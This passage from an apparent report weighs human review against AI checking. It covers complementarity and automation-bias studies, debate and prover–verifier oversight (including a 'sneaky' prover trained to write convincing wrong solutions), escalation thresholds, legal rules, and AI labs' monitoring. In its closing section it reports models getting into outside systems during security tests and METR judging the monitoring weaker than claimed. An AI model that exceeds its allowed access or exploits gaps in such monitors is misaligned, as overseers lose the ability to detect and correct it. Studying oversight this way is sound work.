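The trials described above score an AI checker and a human reviewer separately, but many organisations would rather combine them, by showing the reviewer an AI's verdict or having a person take a last look at work that an AI has approved. This is worthwhile only if the pair does better than either would alone, and often it does not. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect either way. The pair usually beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was more accurate. AI was much weaker then, so cases where it is more accurate than people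 are probably more common now.

### Different mistakes

A person can improve on an AI only by being right where the AI is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often that happens. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. The raters decided, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive, or whether statements about a culture were true. At least three people rated each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The table compares the human answer with the answer from Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models.

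| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

People and Sonnet were about equally accurate, but their errors only partly overlapped. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 78.0% of items, 12.7 percentage points more than Sonnet alone. On the items set aside for testing, the correlation between errors (phi) was 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A human opinion therefore had more potential to correct a model's errors than a second model's opinion did.

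The 78% overstates what a real system could gain, because a perfect chooser also benefits from lucky guesses. If every item were a yes-or-no question and coin flips replaced the raters' answers, the flips would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, and a perfect chooser would reach 83%. Shi and colleagues also picked tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so people had more AI errors to correct than they would in most ordinary work.

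### What help did to the raters' answers

Shi and colleagues also collected judgments from raters who had AI help. In one arrangement, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The raters saw the answers in random order and did not see the model's confidence. In the other, Gemini split the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table shows how often the human answer was right.

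| | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| People with Sonnet's candidate answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| People alone, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| People with Gemini's subtasks | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

With AI help, overall accuracy barely changed, but the raters became much less useful as a check on the AI. In 1,000 items, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. People working alone would answer 127 of those correctly, but people with Sonnet's help would answer only 71. Someone who always picked the right answer when either Sonnet or the person had it would therefore reach about 72% accuracy instead of 78%. People also missed more unsafe plans for an AI agent when they had help. They missed 10% working alone, 19% with Sonnet's candidates, and 15% with Gemini's subtasks.

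Offering several answers did not prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% of the time on a test of emotional understanding. They could not see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they probably found the same wrong answer plausible for similar reasons. The subtasks left raters little to do, since Gemini had already filled in 96% of them on the cultural questions.

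These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran each arrangement as a separate study with different people, and their records do not show random assignment. On the dataset of agent plans, only 11 people supplied all the unassisted judgments. Some of the drop may therefore reflect who took part. The effect on overall accuracy varied widely by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when the law or medicine should treat groups differently, but Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26 points on factual questions. Sonnet could not search the web for those factual questions, but some unassisted raters may have.

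Two mistakes in handling the data nearly produced misleading results, and any organisation that runs a similar comparison could repeat them. The unassisted group mistakenly included older ratings, so on one dataset about seven people voted on each question instead of three. Larger groups vote more accurately, which made help look harmful. On another dataset, the software discarded 26% of unassisted answers because of their format but almost none of the answers from people who had subtasks, which made help look useful. The researchers corrected both mistakes before publishing.

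An alternative is to collect the unassisted person's answer and the AI's, then use a rule to choose between them, usually by comparing confidence. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources. Confidence was too weak a guide, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.64 for agreement among the raters.

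### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. An obvious remedy is to make the person decide first. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students.

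Each physician classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its advice by hand so that it got steadily worse. The advice was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half of the physicians saw the AI's advice before they listened. The others classified each recording first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

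The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians accepted its wrong advice 42% of the time. In that block, the group that judged first got 52% right and the other group got 65%. The gap is less than two standard errors, so the trial is poor evidence that judging first does harm, but it also does not support the idea that it helps.

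The judge-first group's first answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, and in the last three they were more accurate than the physicians' final answers. Some physicians had the right answer and gave it up. The physicians' confidence in their own judgment fell although the accuracy of their first answers had not, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, but 18 said they had noticed a decline when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

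In the first block, the physicians made the opposite mistake and overruled correct advice. The AI was right on 90% of recordings and the physicians on 81%, so they must have done this on at least 8% of recordings. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the same tendency to reject accurate suggestions in favour of a first impression. Critics of human review cite it to argue that a person who checks a better judge only adds noise.

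The trial took place in a laboratory and tested one-word recommendations, without explanations, from an AI that failed unusually fast. Because the blocks always came in the same order, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop in the last block came from the mismatched pictures. But more experienced physicians did no better, so the result does not seem to be specific to students.

### Keeping the two judgments apart

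Having the person judge before seeing the AI's answer is more useful if the person's first answer is final. The person decides, then the AI judges the same item without seeing the person's verdict. Neither answer changes, and someone then examines the items where the two disagree. This order suits work such as screening studies for an evidence review, where each decision takes a person only a few minutes.

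Tracking how often physicians' first answers disagreed with the AI's would also have exposed the failing AI in the heart-sound trial. If the physicians' first answers had been right 80% of the time throughout, with errors unrelated to the AI's, they would have disagreed with the AI on 26% of recordings in the first block, 44% in the second, 50% in the third and 80% in the last. A hospital tracking this figure could have seen the problem growing without knowing any of the correct diagnoses, though the physicians in the trial mostly did not notice it.

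A person still has to do the whole job, and errors get through when the person and the AI make the same one. In Shi and colleagues' data, people and Sonnet gave different answers on at least 28% of items, each of which would need a further decision. When they agreed, they were right at least 69% of the time, which might be little better than the 65% for Sonnet alone. Those items were hard by design, and agreement would be stronger evidence of a right answer on easier work.

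### Reviewers who are sure of a wrong answer

People who miss an AI's error often don't realize they have missed anything. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew some Python each completed six small programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

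Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Seeing tests fail seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between.

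More time and outside sources may not be enough either. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The freelancers got 73% of the answers right with this guidance and 74% without it. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%.

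The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. One participant reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be right. Others found something that matched part of the answer and became more confident in the whole answer. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The guidance was also mediocre. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

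GPT-4 is old and these participants were not specialists, but long use of AI may make specialists worse reviewers too. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation: the more work a machine does, the less its operator practices the skills needed to step in when it fails.

### Three methods for making an answer easier to judge

The freelancers had to find the flaws themselves. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to spare the judge that work, because they hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer. For example, a purchasing manager who would never have thought to look for a missing audit can still read an auditor's register and see that it lists only one certificate.

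In the simplest method, a model writes a critique that lists specific faults in an output. If the critique lists a mismatch between the two certificates claimed in the supplier report and the one shown in the register, the manager has one line to check instead of twelve pages. A false objection wastes a few minutes, as long as the manager can tell it is false. The method fails if the critique misses the worst error, or if the manager trusts the rest of the report because the critique lists no faults there.

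In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either. If one model argues that both foundries passed their audits, the other can quote the register, and the first then has to explain the discrepancy. Each model is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors, and one false step can be enough to defeat an argument. Debate works only if the judge finds true arguments more persuasive than false ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) add in *FindTheFlaws* that debate may fail on harder questions, where a model may reach the right answer by rules of thumb that it cannot fully explain.

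A prover–verifier game trains a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. In a 2024 version by Kirchner and colleagues, a "sneaky" prover learned to write convincing wrong solutions. Solutions that a weak verifier can check reliably should also be easier for people to check. But training a model to be easy to check can make it less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to be easier to check. The rewriting did not reduce accuracy, but the paper leaves measuring how much it helps human readers to future work.

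Some mathematical guarantees for these methods treat the person's judgment as the definition of a correct answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for a person who makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim when the person does it properly, and how often the person does it wrong. If those rates are 10% and 5%, a false claim passes one check at most 15% of the time, and three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time. But someone who misreads a register once is likely to misread it again, so the real figure for three checks could be much higher.

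### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could chat with a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. After going back to the transcripts, Recchia and colleagues suggest that people simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. On the general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they did not, and they did best when they sent none.

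This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without any real checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions, and the model gets 60% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person would score about 48, with lucky guesses, and the model 60. Together they would score 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72. But the person catches no errors on questions they could not already answer, and once a better model gets those 30 right too, the person adds nothing. The transcripts do not prove that people worked this way, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern also did not appear on a second task about long stories.

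OpenAI trained CriticGPT in 2024 to find bugs in code. It improved individual reviewers' work, but according to Shi and colleagues, reviewers working with CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

Most debate experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half of the time. In 2022, a single round of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the judges' errors with human consultants occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, but a 2024 study cited in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended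 version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, found that they did worse when a lone consultant was more persuasive.

However, consultancy is a weak standard of comparison. Its adviser is wrong half the time, so judges gain nothing by trusting it, whereas an ordinary AI model argues for the answer it considers right and usually is right. For someone deciding whether to pay for human review, the relevant comparison is with human judges who simply hear a frontier model argue for its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than such judges.

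### Debate since 2025

In newer experiments, debate still helps people more than a single adviser does. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI models, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, in which a single AI advised them. The paper reports that debate helped both people whose earlier beliefs were accurate and people whose beliefs were not. Consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

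*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a larger gain in accuracy with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged at about 50%. The debate group started ten points lower, so it finished only about six points above the consultancy group's starting point. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance. When weaker AI models acted as judges, the results ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a weaker model will judge a debate as well as a person.

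Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that examined four contests between an overseer and a stronger system. For a given gap in skill, the overseer won most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four contests as the gap widened.

### Naming the error

A critique or debate gives a judge something to check only if it points to the real flaw. *FindTheFlaws* tests whether models can find that flaw, using expert-marked errors in long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. A model first decides whether a solution is flawed and then must name the flaw the experts found. GPT-4o detected flawed science solutions about as well as several other models, but was much worse at naming the error. The table shows how often the best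 model and human experts named the error.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Legal arguments | 82% | 59% |
| Surgical arguments | 82% | 85% |
| Arguments in Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments that misjudge a program | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that judge a program correctly for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

These figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because each row uses whichever model did best. The medical comparison uses one clinician, while the correct answers came from several, and another AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error. The models date from 2025, so current ones probably do better. Even with these limits, the table is strong evidence for AI critics, which were often at least as good as experts at saying what was wrong.

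The last row is less reassuring because its task resembles reading an AI's critique. The reader has to notice that the reasoning is wrong even though the conclusion is right. Experts did this about a quarter of the time, although they also disagreed with each other about what the errors were.

### When help is worth giving

Judging seems easier than finding the answer when an argument leads to something the judge can verify without trusting the AI, such as whether the register lists one certificate or two, or whether a test fails on the old code. The case is much weaker when the judge can only consider whether the argument sounds right, as Shi and colleagues' raters often had to with Sonnet's candidates. A fluent reason for a wrong answer then makes the judge's errors more like the AI's, which removes the benefit of having a person.

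The content of the AI's help may therefore matter more than its timing. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had found, but not its verdict. A model could first show the manager the likely source for each claim, then add critiques, each linked to the document that proves it. No study here has tested that whole sequence.

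Any trial of such a system should report how often people are right on the items the AI gets wrong, both with and without help. Average accuracy could have hidden the drop from 36.7% to 20.6%. Reliably detecting a drop of that size takes about 120 AI errors in each group, or 2,400 randomly chosen outputs per group if 5% are wrong. Most organisations would therefore have to add outputs with known errors to the test, although people may look harder when errors are common. Organisations should also assign reviewers to the groups at random. The results should include the score for accepting every AI answer unread, since 106 people with 20 minutes per question could not beat it.

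## Deciding which outputs still need a person

Once a checker has passed its trial, an organisation has to decide which outputs people should still review. Reviewing everything may waste their time, since people often add little to an AI that is more accurate than they are. If they review nothing, nobody will notice the kinds of error the checker tends to miss. The choice depends mostly on which errors each arrangement lets through, although in some fields the law already settles it.

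### Ten thousand reports a month

Suppose a company produces 10,000 supplier reports a month and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 70% of the wrong reports let 150 through. An AI check that catches 85% lets 75 through, so by this measure the company should replace its reviewers.

But the figure of 75 assumes that the company withholds or redoes every report the checker flags. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the checker flags 1,375 reports, of which 425 are wrong and 950 are correct. Most companies would ask a person to look at the flagged reports. If that person also catches only 70% of errors, about 128 of the flagged errors still go out, which brings the total to about 203. That is more than if people reviewed the reports without an AI check. To do better than people alone, the reviewer has to catch more than about 82% of the flagged errors. That is plausible if each objection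 names the line to check, but much less so if the checker gives only a low score.

The table assumes that clear objections raise the reviewer's catch rate on flagged errors to 90%. It also assumes that each review takes five minutes, that reviewers never reject a correct report, and that their misses are unrelated to the checker's.

| Arrangement | Reports people read | Hours | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
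| People review everything | 10,000 | 833 | 150 |
| AI check alone, flagged reports withheld | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| People decide on flagged reports | 1,375 | 115 | 118 |
| People decide on flagged reports and a random 5% of the rest | 1,806 | 151 | 115 |
| People review everything after the AI check | 10,000 | 833 | 65 |

The random audit hardly lowers the number of escaped errors. A 5% sample of the reports that passed contains about four of the 75 errors, and a reader who catches 70% finds two or three of them. The audit is useful for estimating how many errors get through, though one month's sample gives only a rough figure. If the reader finds three errors in 431 reports, the total among all the reports that passed could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175, before allowing for errors the reader missed. An audit can also reveal kinds of error the checker tends to miss.

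The last row is probably too optimistic. Reviewers who know that an AI has approved a report may read it less carefully, and may miss the same errors as the checker.

### When five of the errors are severe

Suppose five of the 75 errors are severe, such as an invented audit that leads the company to sign with an unsafe supplier. Suppose also that the reviewers miss twice as many errors overall but only one of the severe ones. An ordinary error costs £200, a severe one £50,000 and an hour of review £40. The table leaves out the cost of running the checker and redoing the reports it flags.

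| Arrangement | Ordinary errors | Severe errors | Review time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | £29,800 | £50,000 | £33,300 | £113,100 |
| AI check alone | £14,000 | £250,000 | £0 | £264,000 |
| AI check, and a person looks up every cited audit | £14,000 | £50,000 | £2,700 | £66,700 |

Human review now costs less than half as much as the AI check, although it lets through twice as many errors. The AI check alone would be cheaper only if a severe error cost less than about £12,300.

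The arrangement that takes the least human time has a person do one task, looking up the audits that reports cite. This assumes that 2,000 reports cite an audit, that each lookup takes two minutes, and that the person catches four of the five invented audits. Reviewing a random 5% of reports would be a poor substitute, because it would find at least one of the five severe errors in only about one month in six.

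These results depend on the reviewers being good at catching severe errors. If they missed the same five, full human review would cost about £312,000 and the AI check would be the better choice. The company therefore also needs to measure its reviewers' miss rate for severe errors before it decides to keep them for that purpose.

### When cheaper checking leads to more output

The comparison so far assumes a fixed number of reports. If the AI check makes reports so cheap that the company produces 30,000 a month instead of 10,000, it lets through 225 errors, compared with 150 under human review of the original 10,000. *Flow-by-Flow* uses this argument against the view that nominal human oversight is acceptable once AI makes fewer errors than people. It argues that where errors can do severe harm, the number of serious failures matters, and this can rise even as the error rate falls.

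The paper describes the limit on human review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the available time delays when reviewers fall behind by only 2.6 years. After that, some outputs go unread or each gets less attention. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotions left them less time per application searched less and granted more patents. Those patents were less likely to be valid.

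*Flow-by-Flow* therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review in fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit documents. The company in the example can do this more easily because it decides how many reports to commission. If it can't check the severe risks in 30,000 reports, it can commission fewer.

### Sending uncertain outputs to a person

A company can also escalate the outputs on which the checker is unsure. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. Their judges chose the better of two texts, and the guarantee has the form

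P(judge agrees with people, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where λ is the lowest confidence at which the system accepts a verdict and α is the disagreement rate that the user will tolerate. They set λ as follows:

1. People label about 500 items.
2. The judge evaluates each item several times, and each time its prompt includes a few examples of human preferences. In the main version, every run imitates a different annotator. The judge's confidence is the average probability that these runs give to the preferred answer, so it is low when they disagree.
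3. Starting with the strictest threshold, the program counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above it. It then calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, with 90% confidence.
4. It lowers the threshold until this upper limit exceeds α, and keeps the last threshold that met the target.

The judges form a cascade, and people handle the items that none of them can judge confidently. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the system accepted 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, it accepted 63.2% and met the target in 91.0% of runs. Accepting GPT-4's judgment whenever its stated probability was at least 90% covered 89.6% of the summaries but met the target in only 42% of runs. The models are from 2024, so newer judges might accept more items, but the procedure works with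 any model.

The guarantee covers only agreement with people, including agreement with their mistakes. It also holds only on average across all accepted items, so when few reports are wrong, a checker that approves everything can meet the target, as it can in Calderon and colleagues' test. A company that uses the method for oversight should therefore set the target separately for reports the checker approves, and make α much smaller than the generator's error rate.

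The method also assumes that new items resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, although it accepted slightly fewer items. This is encouraging for a company that changes its generator, but the experiment did not test a change in the kind of task.

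Escalated items may also be hard for people. Annotators agreed with the majority on 81.5% of the items the judges declined and on 90.2% of those the judges accepted. A single reviewer may therefore settle a disputed question of taste without making the answer more reliable.

A confidence threshold also misses the checker's confident errors, which other models often repeat, as Rao and Callison-Burch found. If the checker confidently accepts a plausible invented audit, the report won't reach a person. The company therefore needs some rules that don't depend on confidence. It could escalate every report that cites an audit, every contract above a certain value, and every report for which the checker could not open a source.

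### Withdrawing reviewers in stages

A company can replace human review in stages. At first, the checker runs silently while people review everything. People then read only flagged reports, high-risk passages and a large random sample, which the company can later reduce. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an AI agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, and always requiring approval for some actions. Evidence from one class does not count towards another, so good results on revenue figures do not justify letting a checker approve audits.

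Utah's pilot of AI prescribing is a current example of staged withdrawal, although the AI there writes prescriptions and does not check another AI's work. As Bruce describes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the state approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician's role changes as the number of patients grows:

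| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Reviews a weekly sample |

If physicians find no mistakes among the first 100 patients, the state can be 95% confident that the AI makes mistakes in fewer than about 3% of cases, provided that the physicians would have noticed them. After 500 prescriptions without a mistake, that limit falls to 0.6%. But a dangerous mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

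The short list of treatments matters at least as much as the physicians' reviews, because it limits the harm an unnoticed mistake can do. It also makes review after the fact more reasonable, since a patient can usually stop using an unsuitable cream. Good results would not justify letting the AI prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla* (2026) limits the pilot to twelve months unless the parties extend it. Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring, and its terms of service cannot disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla therefore remains liable after physicians stop reading every prescription.

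A company that copies this approach should tie each step to results, because an output count alone shows only that time has passed. It should also decide in advance what would make it resume human review, such as a severe error that the AI check misses or a new generator. It can resume only if some reviewers have kept their skills and still have time for the work.

### Testing a replacement on its results

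Comparing an AI check with human labels cannot reveal errors that both the people and the AI miss. Some of these errors are discovered later, for example when a supplier fails to deliver or a patient falls ill. An organisation can use such outcomes to compare human review with an AI check.

Gommers and colleagues reported a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI rated each mammogram's risk, and usually only one radiologist read those with lower ratings. In earlier interim results, this reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

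With AI support, screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings also matter, because a system could detect more cancers at screening merely by finding slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

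The result supports replacing one of two human readers in this setting, but not both, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The AI read images rather than checking another AI's output, so we can't use the trial to estimate how often a generator and a checker make the same errors.

The design can be used elsewhere, though. A company could randomly assign supplier reports to human review or an AI check, then count corrections, disputes and failed contracts over the following year. Severe outcomes may be too rare for a small company to learn much from this. If five in every 10,000 reports led to a severe outcome, a month of reports would give little evidence about which arrangement was safer.

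### Who answers for a report nobody read

Even if the AI check does better in such a trial, some critics hold that it cannot take over the reviewer's responsibility. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that an AI checker sometimes errs, so someone has to verify it, and if another AI does that, someone has to verify that AI too. It concludes that when a person is accountable for the output, a person has to do the last check, because approval based on an unverified checker certifies something that nobody has reviewed.

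Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the problem is more serious when models judge reasoning. A program can compare a citation with its source, but no document shows whether a model weighed conflicting evidence well. If training has given several models the same flaw, they will approve it in each other's work, so their agreement adds no outside evidence. The researchers propose writing such reasoning down in a form that a person can inspect and endorse once, so that others can reuse it.

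Both objections apply to the purchasing manager's second model. They apply less to a checker that reads the filed accounts, because its evidence comes from outside the models. If the company has also tested that checker against reports that experts labelled, people have verified the checker, although they have not read every report. The chain of checks then ends with whoever ran the trial and approved its result.

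People routinely take responsibility for work they haven't checked in full. A factory's quality manager answers for thousands of parts after testing a sample, and a finance director signs accounts without recalculating every invoice. Human reviewers also make mistakes, so if fallibility alone meant that someone had to recheck every verdict, human review would need endless rechecking too. Accountability requires a person to be responsible for the checking system, but it doesn't follow that a person must read each output.

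This responsibility is only nominal unless the person knows the checker's measured miss rate and has the power to stop it. *Flow-by-Flow* cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for an automated system without real control over it. Jarmak likewise recommends assigning responsibility only where control exists. A manager who must approve 500 reports a day and cannot pause the generator lacks that control, even if the manager's name is on every report.

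Having someone answer for the system as a whole also does little for a person harmed by a single error. Someone wrongly refused a loan gains little from hearing that 99% of refusals are correct. They need someone who can look at their case and change the decision, even if routine human review of every application would catch fewer errors than the AI check.

### Where the law requires a person

European law gives people a right to human review of automated decisions in many cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention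 and contest the result.

A decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR is still covered if a second AI checks it, because both steps are automated. It is also still covered if a person approves every result without looking. European regulators' guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The UK loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tighter limits for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

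Article 14 of the EU's AI Act generally requires only that people be able to oversee a high-risk system. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. An AI check can't replace either of them, however accurate it is. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 December 2027.

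Courts have been similarly strict about lawyers' filings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which a California appeals court decided in September 2025, a lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his briefs and then checked them for errors with other AI tools. He did not read them before filing. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 and held that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified".

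The court did not award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers had not reported the false quotations either. In *Gauthier v. Goodyear* (2024), a federal court in Texas fined a lawyer $2,000 for a filing that cited invented cases, although he said he had tried to check it with a legal research company's AI feature.

A program that looks up every citation would probably have caught these errors more reliably than a tired lawyer. Under the *Noland* rule, however, it could only supplement the lawyer's reading. Where such a rule applies, an organisation can use a good AI check to reduce errors, but it still has to put in the hours of human review.

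### Monitoring inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories rely on AI checks in some of the places where a missed error could do the most harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring of staff use of the company's models. Some of this monitoring examines records after the work is done, while other controls can block an action before it takes effect. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, although Claude is one of the models being assessed.

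Some sets of records are too large for people to review in full. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had got into real outside systems during security tests. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff discovered that set while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reading the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would have taken people more than 760,000 hours.

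The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to measure the search's miss rate. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The earlier failure shows that even an accurate checker misses records that never reach it, so someone has to confirm that the search covers everything it should.

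METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how hard it is to judge such a system from outside. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

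Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

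None of the methods that suit supplier reports works well here. A laboratory cannot wait for catastrophes to estimate a miss rate, a random audit will almost never include one, and planted examples may be easier to detect than real ones. Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason for confidence with each stronger model.

Monitors that examine a model's internal activity might eventually give better evidence, because they do not depend only on what the model writes. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Until they are, human approval is most justified for actions that nobody could undo, such as giving a model access to systems outside the laboratory's control.

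## Recording who verified what

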